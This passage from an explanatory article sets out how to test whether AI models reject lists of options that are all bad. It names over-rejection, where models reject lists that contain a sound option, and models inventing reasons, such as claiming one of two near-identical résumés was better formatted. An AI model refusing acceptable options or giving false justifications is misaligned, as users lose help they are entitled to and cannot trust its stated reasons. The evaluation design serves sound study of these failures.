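| Models, on average | 41% | 82% |

People liked both sets of added alternatives about equally, but the models chose GPT-5's twice as often. The two sets belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a test that uses one model's alternatives to measure whether other models will choose something outside a given list may mostly measure how much they prefer that model's writing.

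On dilemmas where most people chose one of the two original options, the models did so only about half the time. This tendency is similar to over-rejection, but isn't strictly the same because these dilemmas have no answer key.

In a separate task, Choi and colleagues asked models to write alternatives and had evaluators compare them with those written by people. GPT-5's alternatives won 68% of their comparisons overall, and those written by people won 24%. On feasibility, though, the two were nearly even, at 44% and 43%. Hao and colleagues found a similar weakness, with models scoring lowest on whether a plan could work in practice. An alternative that an assistant suggests should therefore count only if the user could carry it out. Choi and colleagues explicitly told the models to find alternatives, so the study doesn't show whether the models would suggest any to a user who only asked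 which of two options to take.

### A crossed test

A sound test of whether an assistant rejects bad lists needs lists whose right answer is known in advance. Suppose a researcher has experts assemble 100 lists in which every option has a serious fault. As with the matched lists for training, she makes a good version of each, here by replacing one bad option with a sound one. On the homeowner's list, the $600 repair could replace the uninsured contractor's quote.

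She then presents each list in four ways. The user asks either "Which is best?" or "Should I take any of these?", and either states the outside option or leaves it out. The homeowner could state hers by saying that the tarpaulin will hold until spring, when she can have the roof done for $500. With 200 lists, this makes 800 prompts:

| Question | Outside option | Right answer, good list | Right answer, all-bad list |
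|---|---|---|---|
| Which is best? | Stated | Pick the sound option | Reject, then rank in case the user must choose |
| Which is best? | Not stated | Pick the sound option | Reject on a stated assumption, then rank |
| Should I take any? | Stated | Yes, the sound one | No |
| Should I take any? | Not stated | Yes, the sound one | No, on a stated assumption |

Asking both questions about both good and bad lists helps to explain failures. If an assistant rejects 90 of the bad lists when asked "Should I take any?" but only 40 when asked "Which is best?", it can recognise bad options but often doesn't mention them unprompted, much like the models that rejected wrong exam answers only after a warning. If it rejects 40 either way, it probably can't tell that the options are bad. The good lists help to show whether the wording itself causes rejections, because "Should I take any?" implies that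 the answer may be no. An assistant influenced by that wording will reject more good lists too.

Comparing the versions that state the outside option with those that don't shows whether the assistant uses it. The researcher should also add some lists where waiting would be harmful, such as the homeowner's three roofing quotes when the tarpaulin is failing, and count rejecting every option there as an error. When the outside option isn't stated, asking whether the roof can wait is also a reasonable reply. The researcher should count such questions separately, as Alsayed did with deferrals, to reveal whether an assistant is lowering its error rate by asking about everything.

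### Scoring the verdict

Here is how four imaginary assistants might do on one version of the prompt:

| Assistant | Bad lists rejected, of 100 | Good lists rejected, of 100 | Sound option picked, of 100 | Overall rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 10 | 88 | 50% |
| Rejects at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Always rejects | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Never rejects | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

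The overall rejection rate doesn't distinguish the careful assistant from the random one. Both reject 50% of the lists, as a perfect assistant would, because half the lists are bad. The rejection rate on bad lists alone is also misleading, because the assistant that always rejects gets a perfect score. Subtracting the over-rejection rate from the correct-rejection rate gives 80 points for the careful assistant and zero for the other three. The researcher also needs the column for sound options, because the careful assistant recommended a bad option on two of the 90 good lists it accepted.

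Even the careful assistant may be less useful than its score suggests. Suppose only one in ten of users' lists is all bad. Out of 1,000 lists, the assistant would correctly reject 90 of the 100 bad ones but also wrongly reject 90 of the 900 that contain an acceptable option, so half of its rejections would be mistakes. If it wrongly rejected 2% of those 900 lists instead of 10%, it would make only 18 such mistakes, and 83% of its rejections would be right. A developer should estimate how often users' lists are all bad before deciding whether a result is good enough.

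Small differences between assistants shouldn't count for much, because a rate of 90% measured on 100 bad lists has a margin of error of about six points.

### Scoring the ranking and the reason

The conditional ranking needs its own score. Experts can rank the options in advance, and the score is the share of pairs that the assistant puts in the same order. If the correct ranking for the homeowner is the expensive contractor first, the uninsured one second and the crew that covers up rot third, an assistant that swaps the last two gets two of the three pairs right. An assistant that ranks all three correctly but recommends the first gets a full score for the ranking and still gives bad advice. Where every option is dangerous, the assistant should not rank them.

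An assistant's reason matters because the assistant can reach the right verdict by luck. Castleman and colleagues found models justifying a choice between equal candidates by claiming one résumé was better formatted, when the two looked much the same. In the crossed test, the researcher knows which fault each option has, so she can check whether the assistant names it. She can also repair the fault and ask again. If the assistant says the expensive quote is bad because of its price, cutting the price to $600 should change the verdict. If it still rejects every option, price wasn't the real reason, or not the only one.

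Rewording the same list is another useful check, but researchers should report inconsistent verdicts separately instead of counting them as deferrals. Alsayed's strictest method judged three versions of each answer and deferred on all three unless it reached the same firm verdict on each. On the final set, this withheld 11 more verdicts, ten of which had agreed with the reference.
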